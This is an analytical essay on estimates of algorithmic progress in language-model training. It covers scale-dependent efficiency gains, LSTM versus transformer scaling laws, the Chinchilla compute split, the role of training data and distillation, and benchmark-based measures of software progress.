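Both Epoch AI regressions assume that a better algorithm cuts the compute requirement by the same factor for every model. A method that halves the compute needed for a model the size of GPT-2 should also halve it for a model a thousand times larger. Researchers could then measure each gain once, on a small model, and multiply the gains together.

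Ho and colleagues had doubts about this when they published their estimate. Their doubling time implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2014 to 2023, but they had not seen even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They thought this unsurprising, since early researchers probably never trained language models with that much compute. But they warned that some innovations may stop helping as models grow, and that recent ones may do little or nothing for small models. They did not think their results were compelling evidence that modern methods could make a tiny model as good as a huge one.

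### When two curves have different slopes

Suppose two training methods reach the same loss with 10¹⁵ FLOP. To halve the reducible loss (the part above the minimum, E), a developer needs 10,000 times more compute with the old method but only 1,000 times more with the new one.

| Compute with the new method | Reducible loss | Compute the old method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 1 | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 1 |
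| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1/2 | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1/4 | 10²³ FLOP | 100 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1/8 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000 |

The new method's compute-equivalent gain rises tenfold with every thousandfold increase in compute. If compute budgets double every six months, they grow about a thousandfold in five years. Anyone who keeps comparing new models with the old method will then measure progress of 58% a year, even if researchers make no further algorithmic improvements.

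In the paper they released in November 2025 and revised a year later, Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function, f(C), of the compute C used with the new method. Suppose the loss is E + A/C^a with the old method and E + B/C^b with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If a and b are equal, C cancels out, so the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the new method's curve is steeper and the gain grows as compute increases. In the example above, b/a is 4/3, so the gain grows in proportion to the cube root of compute.

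### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues first looked for the 22,000-fold gain in small experiments. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the versions could reach. That loss equals a perplexity of about 200, so these are very poor language models.

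| Change | What the component does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block instead of after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Tells the model the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms the numbers inside each block | 1.17 |
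| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | A simpler way to normalize | 1.09 |
| A different learning-rate schedule | Shrinks the adjustments during training | under 1.05 |

None of these gains is large, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. Gundlach and colleagues also built an early-style transformer, with the older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the individual gains predicts that the modern version is 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured factor was only 1.33. When they compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the older kind of network, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. The shortfall is a factor of about 2.7 in both comparisons, and it is the same shortfall rather than a separate one, because it comes from the same four changes.

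Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably work worse than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one component at a time therefore exaggerates how much each one contributed. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the factor of 1.33 comes from lines fitted through many training runs, while individual training curves give 2.7, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55.

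Some innovations are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for them from the literature. They assumed a threefold gain from better data, a 1.6-fold gain from better tokenizers and a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only part of the network. These bring the small-scale total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained. The true total may be lower, because this calculation multiplies separate gains, and the experiments had shown that doing so can overstate the result.

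### LSTMs against transformers

To see whether scale could explain the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, early-style transformers and modern transformers at 12 or more sizes each, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. They used the same web text and tokenizer for every model and tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of network. They then fitted a power law with a minimum loss of 1.9 to the best loss at each level of compute.

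| Network | Coefficient | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Early-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The switch from LSTMs to transformers changed the exponent a lot, but later improvements to the transformer hardly changed it. Putting the first and last rows into the formula for f(C) gives a gain of about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, 37-fold at 10¹⁷ and 91-fold at 10¹⁸. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 2.4.

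A gain that varies this much could explain why estimates for the transformer disagree. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues put it at upwards of 50-fold, which is the gain on these curves at about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. (The regression of Ho and colleagues gave less than 10-fold.)

Sanderson and colleagues also explain why the transformer might do relatively badly in small runs. It compares every token with every other token, so the compute this step needs grows with the square of the text's length. They argue that this overhead is impractical at low compute, and cite earlier work in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scales. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the fitted curves for the two architectures cross at a very small scale, around 10¹³ FLOP, and the transformer is ahead above that.

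### The Chinchilla rebalancing

The other innovation whose gain grows with scale is a rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. In 2020, a group at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any increase in compute on a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues replaced this rule with the one they used for Chinchilla, which increases parameters and data in equal proportion.

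Gundlach and colleagues calculated the loss under each rule from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, rather than training models to measure this gain. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters, trained on only 43 billion tokens of text. The Chinchilla rule reaches the same loss with 3.7 times less compute.

However, the calculation uses the scaling law's original constants. The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give a smaller gain, especially for large budgets.

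| Budget with the Kaplan rule | Gain, original constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 46 | 17 |

In both versions, the gain grows quickly with scale and fits Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2- to 4-fold for the largest models of their time. The correction also doesn't change Gundlach and colleagues' overall total. They measured the transformer's gain with a balanced split and then used this calculation to work out what it would have been under the Kaplan rule, so a smaller gain from rebalancing means a larger one from the transformer.

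### A total of 3,360

Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget they assume for a 2023 model. At that budget, the total gain over an LSTM is about 3,360-fold. They compare each factor's contribution by its logarithm because the factors multiply.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers with the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
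| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-independent innovations | 2.6 | 12% |

The first two rows, the scale-dependent innovations, together contribute 88% of the gain. Scaling up accounts for only part of that 88%, because the early-style transformer already beat the LSTM by a factor of about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP. The growth from 6-fold to about 1,300-fold required larger training runs, and it makes up roughly two-thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

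A 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 averages 2.1-fold a year, so the compute requirement halves about every 11 months. The regression implies a 22,000-fold gain, which is 6.5 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data selection, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

The 6.5-fold gap depends heavily on the assumed compute budget. As Epoch AI points out, this budget comes from a trend line through notable models and is well below that of the largest training runs. DeepMind had already used 45 times that budget for Chinchilla in 2022. At that scale, the fitted curves give a gain of about 15,000-fold, and the gap almost disappears. But most of the models that Ho and colleagues analyzed used less than 10²² FLOP. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the gain is only about 540-fold, and the gap widens to a factor of 40. The gap is therefore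 a poor measure of how much progress came from innovations that Gundlach and colleagues left out.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress may have been much slower for small models, only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years. I expect the comparison to favor algorithms once better data and tokenizers are included, since the small-scale total was then 76-fold.

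### Choosing a reference

If gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on which old method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise identical. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year. They are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, in which every token passes through the whole network, so the growth rate under that comparison is zero.

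Both rates are correct. The first measures how much compute a developer would need today if nobody had invented the transformer, while the second measures how much a developer with a good transformer has gained since last year. Someone forecasting the effect of future research probably cares more about the second, which could be zero even if the historical rate measured against LSTMs was fast.

The zero depends on the assumption that the mixture-of-experts gain is twofold at every scale, which may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. In one, it is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP, and in the other it is 20-fold at only 10²⁰ FLOP. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a post that announced the paper, reads another study as showing a 3-fold gain when the model uses one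 in 8 of its experts and a 6-fold gain when it uses one in 32. The commenter adds that mixture-of-experts models need more text per active parameter, so comparing them with other models trained on the same amount of text understates the gain.

These figures differ widely. But if the gain does grow with scale, the imagined series would show some progress even against ordinary transformers, and scale-dependent innovations would account for more than 88% of the total.

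### Is the eight-month figure an artefact?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026. He argues that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of Epoch AI's method. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2018 models, and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025 models. Suppose also that developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only build larger ones, without improving the algorithms. According to Byrnes, Epoch AI's method would still show an extra tenfold gain over those seven years, or about 39% a year.

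Byrnes thinks that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have probably brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate includes a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5 for five changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and another factor of 2 for tricks they left out.

As a check, he looks at the cost of matching GPT-2, which fell about 600-fold in seven years. He attributes a factor of 5 to learning algorithms, 6 to cheaper hardware, 2.5 to faster code and 8 to better data. These are guesses that multiply to the right total, so the check shows only that his account is possible.

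A commenter on the post raised a good objection. Ho and colleagues had many models from after 2018, with different dates and amounts of compute. If later transformers were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the regression should find no progress among them. Byrnes didn't really answer this. He replied that he was describing a procedure with odd properties and a result that is easy to misunderstand, not accusing Epoch AI of a mistake.

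The objection is not decisive because the regression included models other than transformers. The preferred formula has one set of exponents for all models, so it underestimates how much transformers gain from extra compute and attributes the rest to the passage of time.

Suppose the regression estimates an exponent of 0.080, halfway between those of the LSTM and the modern transformer, and compute doubles every six months. By a rough calculation, the regression would then show progress of about 25% a year among transformers that never improve. A direct comparison with LSTMs would give 71%. The eight-month estimate corresponds to 180% a year, so this error alone can't explain most of that figure.

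The calculation is crude because Ho and colleagues estimated quite different exponents and left out the minimum loss. Their alternative formulas, with separate or changing exponents, predicted the scores about as well as the one they preferred, so the data were too noisy to show which formula was right.

"Mostly an artefact" therefore seems too strong a description of the regression. But Byrnes is right about how people interpret the result. The switch to transformers was a real advance, but the regression spreads it evenly over a decade. A reader who sees a halving every eight months will naturally imagine a steady supply of new ideas, but the experiments provide little evidence of one.

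In Epoch AI's essay, Ho largely agrees that scale-dependent innovations help explain the fast estimates, although he doesn't consider the case a "slam-dunk". He notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data probably explains this improvement more easily than an old innovation that becomes more valuable with scale.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

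According to Epoch AI, the experiments in the paper's first version reached about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. Extending the transformer's curve to 2023 compute budgets means extrapolating by at least four orders of magnitude.

To match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, an LSTM would need about 3,360 times more compute, or 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This estimate extrapolates the LSTM's curve much further than the transformer's, to more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the experiments. Nobody knows whether LSTMs would follow the same power law that far.

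Extrapolating this far greatly magnifies small errors in the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. When they held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they held the coefficients fixed instead, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but this test is less informative because it also changes the losses within the range of the experiments. The two scale-dependent innovations accounted for most of the gain in every case.

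A change of only about 0.0065 in one exponent changes the difference by 25%. The statistical error is 0.001 or less, but estimates vary much more between studies. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 for transformers, another group found values from 0.092 to 0.106 with similar methods, and Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with different text and another tokenizer. The relevant quantity is the difference between two exponents from the same study, which should be more reliable than either one alone, but a 25% error still does not seem unlikely.

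The paper's estimate of the total gain changed between versions, which is another sign of this sensitivity. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, gives a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the figure in the November version, though the share from scale-dependent innovations hardly changed.

The choice of LSTM could also bias the result. Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer network. They also tested two layers, which did worse at every size and had a lower exponent, so using them would have made the transformer look even better. But this holds only for tiny models. Someone training an LSTM with 10²⁵ FLOP would be unlikely to use only one layer, and might find a better way to scale it.

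Uneven tuning may also have affected the comparison. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings might shrink the difference or even change the slope. However, their models processed only 128 tokens at a time, so the experiments may understate the transformer's advantage on longer texts.

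The experiments also kept the training data fixed and left out post-training. Better data could also change the slope, and reinforcement learning may work only in models above a certain size. Forethought finds suggestive evidence of such a threshold, but no experiment that measures the gain as a function of compute.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, provides one independent check. The main contest allows about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and keeps the data fixed. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that efficiency at this scale improved 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. The earlier version of the scaling experiments implies almost the same rate at 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 155-fold in total between 2012 and 2023.

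The match is weaker than it looks, because most of the 155-fold gain came from replacing LSTMs, and the speedrun contains only transformers. For 2019 to 2023, the years both sources cover, the scaling experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain, compared with 6.77-fold at the speedrun rate. Gundlach thinks the experiments probably missed some innovations. The speedrun may also overstate progress, since some of its tricks work only in that contest or at that model size.

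Forethought uses the same 155-fold gain but spreads it over 2017 to 2025, which gives a doubling time of about 13 months. Over the eleven years that Gundlach uses, the doubling time is 18 months. Both are clearly longer than eight months, so the evidence for slower progress at a fixed, small scale is fairly good, even if the 3,360-fold total is not reliable.

### Finding large gains with small experiments

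If the best innovations help most in large training runs, researchers may need large runs to find them. Gundlach and colleagues argue that such an innovation can look modest or even harmful at small scale, so limits on compute would slow discovery as well as reduce the benefit. Forethought similarly argues that if the transformer had not yet been discovered, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold at today's scale, so researchers would need much less skill to notice its advantage.

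Critics of this view reply that the largest advances first appeared in tiny experiments. The original training runs for the transformer, mixture-of-experts language models and multi-query attention (a change that saves memory when a model runs) used around 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, which takes a few hours on one modern chip. A gain that grows with scale can still be obvious in a small run. The transformer, for example, beat the LSTM several times over at 10¹⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of 10¹⁹.

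The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues support this reply. Their final runs took three days on eight V100 chips, which date from 2017, and were enough to reveal the difference in slope. The 3,360-fold estimate depends on extrapolating from small runs to large ones. If that extrapolation is sound, a small laboratory could have used the same method to predict how valuable the transformer would become.

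The Chinchilla correction is a better example of an advance that required scale. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules differ by only 10% to 20% in efficiency, which is easy to miss. Byrnes suggests that the error went uncorrected until 2022 because it made little difference before training runs became huge, and because exposing it took many expensive runs.

Small experiments can also overstate gains. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Testing each idea at several model sizes would expose some of these failures, since the gain would shrink as the models grew, but it would miss problems that appear only in models larger than those tested.

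The dispute is therefore about how well researchers can predict a gain from smaller runs. The famous examples may make this look too easy, because an advance as large as the transformer is the easiest kind to spot early. The many smaller improvements that laboratories keep secret may be much harder to judge without a large training run.

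## Better data and broader measures of capability

Gundlach and colleagues kept the training text fixed in their experiments, so they could not show how much developers have gained from better text. Ho and colleagues' 2024 regression could not separate better text from better use of the same text. It also measured only how well models predict old text, which largely misses skills such as algebra and programming.

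Developers increasingly choose training text to raise scores on mathematics, coding and factual questions, but more worked algebra problems do little to help a model predict an encyclopedia. Byrnes therefore expects better data to improve benchmark scores but probably not perplexity. If he is right, better data explains much of the recent progress on benchmarks but less of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study estimated from perplexity. Better data improves perplexity mainly when it resembles the test text, like the Wikipedia articles that helped the GPT-3 replication so much.

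### Millidge's argument

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), argues that forecasters should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of calling everything except compute "algorithmic". In his experience, few purely algorithmic changes in recent years have had a large effect. The main one was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and even that depended heavily on the choice of problems.

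His best example compares two families of open models. Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. However, Qwen3's training set was also bigger, so some of its lead comes from extra compute.

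Millidge compares the result to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. A child whose parents have prepared them for an exam since birth will score higher than an equally bright child who has never seen one. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those.

Millidge also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI laboratories as far as he could tell. This shows that laboratories think better data is worth a lot, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves. Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence. He proposed training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

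### Old and new recipes on old and new data

Patel and Han ran an experiment much like this in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published model recipe and one public training set. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training data, to UltraFineWeb. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested them on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions.

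| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | Interval per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12.0 | 1.51 | 1.45 to 1.57 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.19 to 1.29 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |

If the gains from recipes and data multiplied, the total would be 44-fold, but the joint estimate of 1.57-fold a year compounds to 15-fold over six years. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But gains that are independent in test scores aren't necessarily independent in compute, because the same rise in score can be equivalent to a large increase in compute for a weak model and a much smaller one for a stronger model.

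This makes data's share of the gain ambiguous. Suppose both separate gains are measured from the 2019 baseline. If the new data comes first, it accounts for a factor of 12 in the 15-fold gain, or 92% on a logarithmic scale. If the new recipe comes first, the data adds a factor of only about 4, or 52%. Data contributes more than the recipe in both cases, but only slightly more in the second.

The choice of test probably inflates the measured gains from better data. UltraFineWeb consists of text selected with a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model's performance, usually measured on benchmarks like those in OLMES. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, but a programming test might well reverse that ranking. Patel and Han say that other benchmarks would give very different numbers.

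Patel and Han may also have underestimated the gain from recipes. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where the data is fixed, contestants improved efficiency about 1.6-fold a year, compared with Patel and Han's estimate of 1.24-fold, though the speedrun probably overstates the gain. Patel and Han mainly tuned the learning rate, and they warn that the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars.

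It is also unclear whether the result holds for large models. DeepMind used about 60,000 times more compute for Chinchilla than Patel and Han used for their largest runs. Careful filtering helps small models a lot because they can store little of their training data. Large models can store more, and they need so much text that a developer who filters aggressively has to repeat the remainder dozens of times. Patel and Han's measure also excludes what they argue was the main benefit of model research, which was to make large training runs possible at all by preventing instability and memory shortages.

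Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger comparison, the 2024 project DataComp-LM, which tested new and historical datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Its researchers claimed a 10-fold gain in efficiency for their own curated dataset, but most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. This suggests that careful curation can improve efficiency much more than switching between ordinary web datasets. Gundlach and colleagues allowed a factor of three for data in their small-scale total of 76-fold. With a factor of ten, the total would be about 250-fold, still far below 22,000.

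### Distillation

Developers can also get better training data from a better model. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model learns much faster than it would from ordinary text. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of BERT, an earlier language model, while using 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. By the usual measure, that is a more than 30-fold gain in training efficiency.

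Estimates of a distilled model's training compute usually leave out the larger model it learned from. Distilling DistilBERT took 3% of BERT's compute, but BERT had to be trained first, so the first DistilBERT took 103% in total. Anyone who distills BERT later does save compute, because BERT already exists. But distillation alone doesn't help the developer of the most capable model, who has no better model to imitate.

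Synthetic data raises the same problem when a larger model generates it. A study that counts only the compute used in the final training run will mistake gains from the larger model's compute for improvements in software.

### GPT-2 for $73

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, that cost about $43,000. Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model with public code, now matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks called CORE. Training it takes three hours on eight H100 chips and costs $73. The cost of reaching GPT-2's performance on CORE fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months.

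That is the same halving time that Erdil and Besiroglu found for image classifiers, but the match is a coincidence. They counted operations, while this comparison is in dollars and includes the effect of better hardware. Chip-hours fell 224-fold, from 5,376 to 24, and the price of a chip-hour fell from $8 to about $3. The drop in chip-hours reflects both better software and faster chips, since an H100 does far more in an hour than a TPU v3.

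The table shows which factors in Byrnes's split of the 600-fold reduction also reduce the number of operations.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis | Reduces operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 30% more operations per dollar each year | No |
| Learning algorithms | 5 | His reading of the literature | Yes |
| Faster code | 2.5 | Guess | No |
| Better data | 8 | Guess | Yes |

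Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it 40-fold, which is 1.7-fold a year, or a halving every 16 months. So even a cost that halves every nine months is compatible with software progress at about half the speed of the headline estimates.

Byrnes published this split seven months before Patel and Han measured nearly the same thing. His factors of 8 for data and 5 for algorithms are close to their 12.0 and 3.7, which is impressive for guesses. However, they found that data and algorithms together gave only a 15-fold gain. If the same holds for nanochat, hardware and faster code must account for a factor of 40, compared with Byrnes's estimate of 15. That isn't implausible, because his hardware figure comes from an average trend rather than a comparison of these two chips.

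The result also depends on using CORE as the measure. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from FineWeb-Edu, a carefully selected set of educational pages. Educational text should help with CORE's questions about reasoning and knowledge, but it would probably help much less on a test of how well the model predicts ordinary web pages.

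### One scale for many benchmarks

No single benchmark suits both GPT-2 and today's models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind got around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function from the ImageNet regression, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted C, D and α for all models and benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

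The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, to 0 and its α to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. The gap would be wider on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and the same α, where the predicted scores would be 40% and 66%.

To estimate software progress, the researchers related capability to training compute, F:

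C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the model's software. Within a family of models that share algorithms and data, b is constant, so the researchers could estimate k by comparing models of different sizes. They averaged k over three families of Meta's Llama models and got 0.168. They then calculated b for each model that set a new record for capability and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Matching one year of that improvement without better software would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, which means the compute required for a given capability halved every 4.6 months.

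| Model family | k | Yearly rise in b | Gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Together, the intervals run from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold, though Ho's later summary starts the range at 2-fold. A small change in k has a large effect because it affects the estimate in two ways. If compute does less for capability, more of the improvement must come from software, so b rises faster, and each unit of b is also worth more compute. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

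The method covers mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and it doesn't require a single benchmark to last a decade. But it assumes that k is the same at every scale and date, and the experiments with LSTMs and transformers suggest that some innovations change the slope.

Epoch AI still maintains the capability index that came out of this work. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026, which should make the uncertainty in the capability scores easier to justify. The announcement doesn't include a new estimate of the rate of software progress.

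### Catching up or moving ahead

The Rosetta Stone researchers dropped distilled models from their analysis because the compute of the final training run doesn't reflect everything that went into them. Scher, whose analysis for MIRI found progress of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, calls this unprincipled because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. Outsiders often can't tell from public information whether they did.

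Including distilled models and excluding them both make sense, because the two choices answer different questions. Scher wants to know how quickly others can catch up, meaning how fast the compute needed to repeat a capability falls once someone has reached it. Distillation accounts for a large part of that fall. Someone who wants to know how quickly the best models would improve with fixed compute should leave distillation out, since it can't take a developer past the best existing model. The choice may not matter much, as the Rosetta Stone paper reports similar results when distilled models are included.

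Scher gives an example of fast catch-up. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model did better on benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That implies a gain in training efficiency of about 40-fold a year, though the estimate again rests on a single pair of models, and the newer one reasons at length before it answers.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found a much slower rate. They analyzed the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with separate terms for training compute, release period and developer. The developer term partly addresses Whitfill's objection about selection bias, because it allows for some laboratories being better than others. Progress shared by all developers multiplied effective compute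 by 7.5 between the first release period, centered on early 2023, and the last, centered on late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year.

The differences between developers were larger than this shared progress. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. Microsoft makes the Phi models, which Millidge cites as proof of what better data can do for a model of fixed size. The 60-fold advantage fits his argument, but it would also fit if Microsoft chose data that resembles the test. DeepSeek's low figure is also a reason for caution about these estimates, because few people in the field would rank its engineers that far behind Microsoft's.

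### From 1.1-fold to 300-fold

When Ho collected the available estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026, their error bars ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The table combines the main estimates with two from outside his list. Some of the ranges are 95% intervals, while MIRI's is an 80% interval and Patel and Han's covers one standard deviation.

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Gain per year | Range |
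|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Ten easy benchmarks, small models | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.65 |
| Ho and colleagues | Perplexity | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and two co-authors | Length of tasks that models complete | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | 3.5-fold | not given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Ten benchmarks, catching up | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

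Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers measured. The fastest rate includes distillation and post-training, and the slowest comes from tiny models with neither. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, quotes a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The low end is about pre-training and perplexity, while the high end is about catching up on benchmarks with every available method, so the range does not represent uncertainty about a single quantity.

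Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves 10-fold a year for all training, but he finds the implications hard to believe. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models don't look that different as algorithms. Ho thinks better data explains most of this discrepancy and gains that grow with scale explain another important part, but he isn't sure that they account for all of it. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

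His comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 gave a gain of only 2-fold to 5-fold a year, or a total of 32-fold to 3,000-fold over five years. The comparison covers everything that changed, including the training data and any help from larger models, so it can't show how much of the gain came from algorithms. It is still a useful check on the higher estimates, since 10-fold a year would have produced a 100,000-fold gain over the same period.

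Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress if developers train for the tests. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more skeptical of fast rates of progress, because models that improve on benchmarks usually improve at other tasks as well. Nobody has measured how much training for the tests exaggerates progress.

### The gain from reasoning

Post-training changed a lot in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach it to work through a problem in many steps before answering. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement.

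They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's ordinary models. They used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1, then divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, the model OpenAI had probably started from. This ratio, the compute-equivalent gain, was about 9-fold on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Estimates from other benchmarks and pairs of models ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, centered around 10-fold. The extra training most likely took less than 20% of the original compute.

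Some of this gain comes from the extra compute that reasoning models use each time they answer, so it isn't a saving in the usual sense. Ho and Berg separated the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. They assumed it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional reasoning training. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, each worth roughly a factor of three. Extended thinking multiplied the length of the model's output by 10 to 20.

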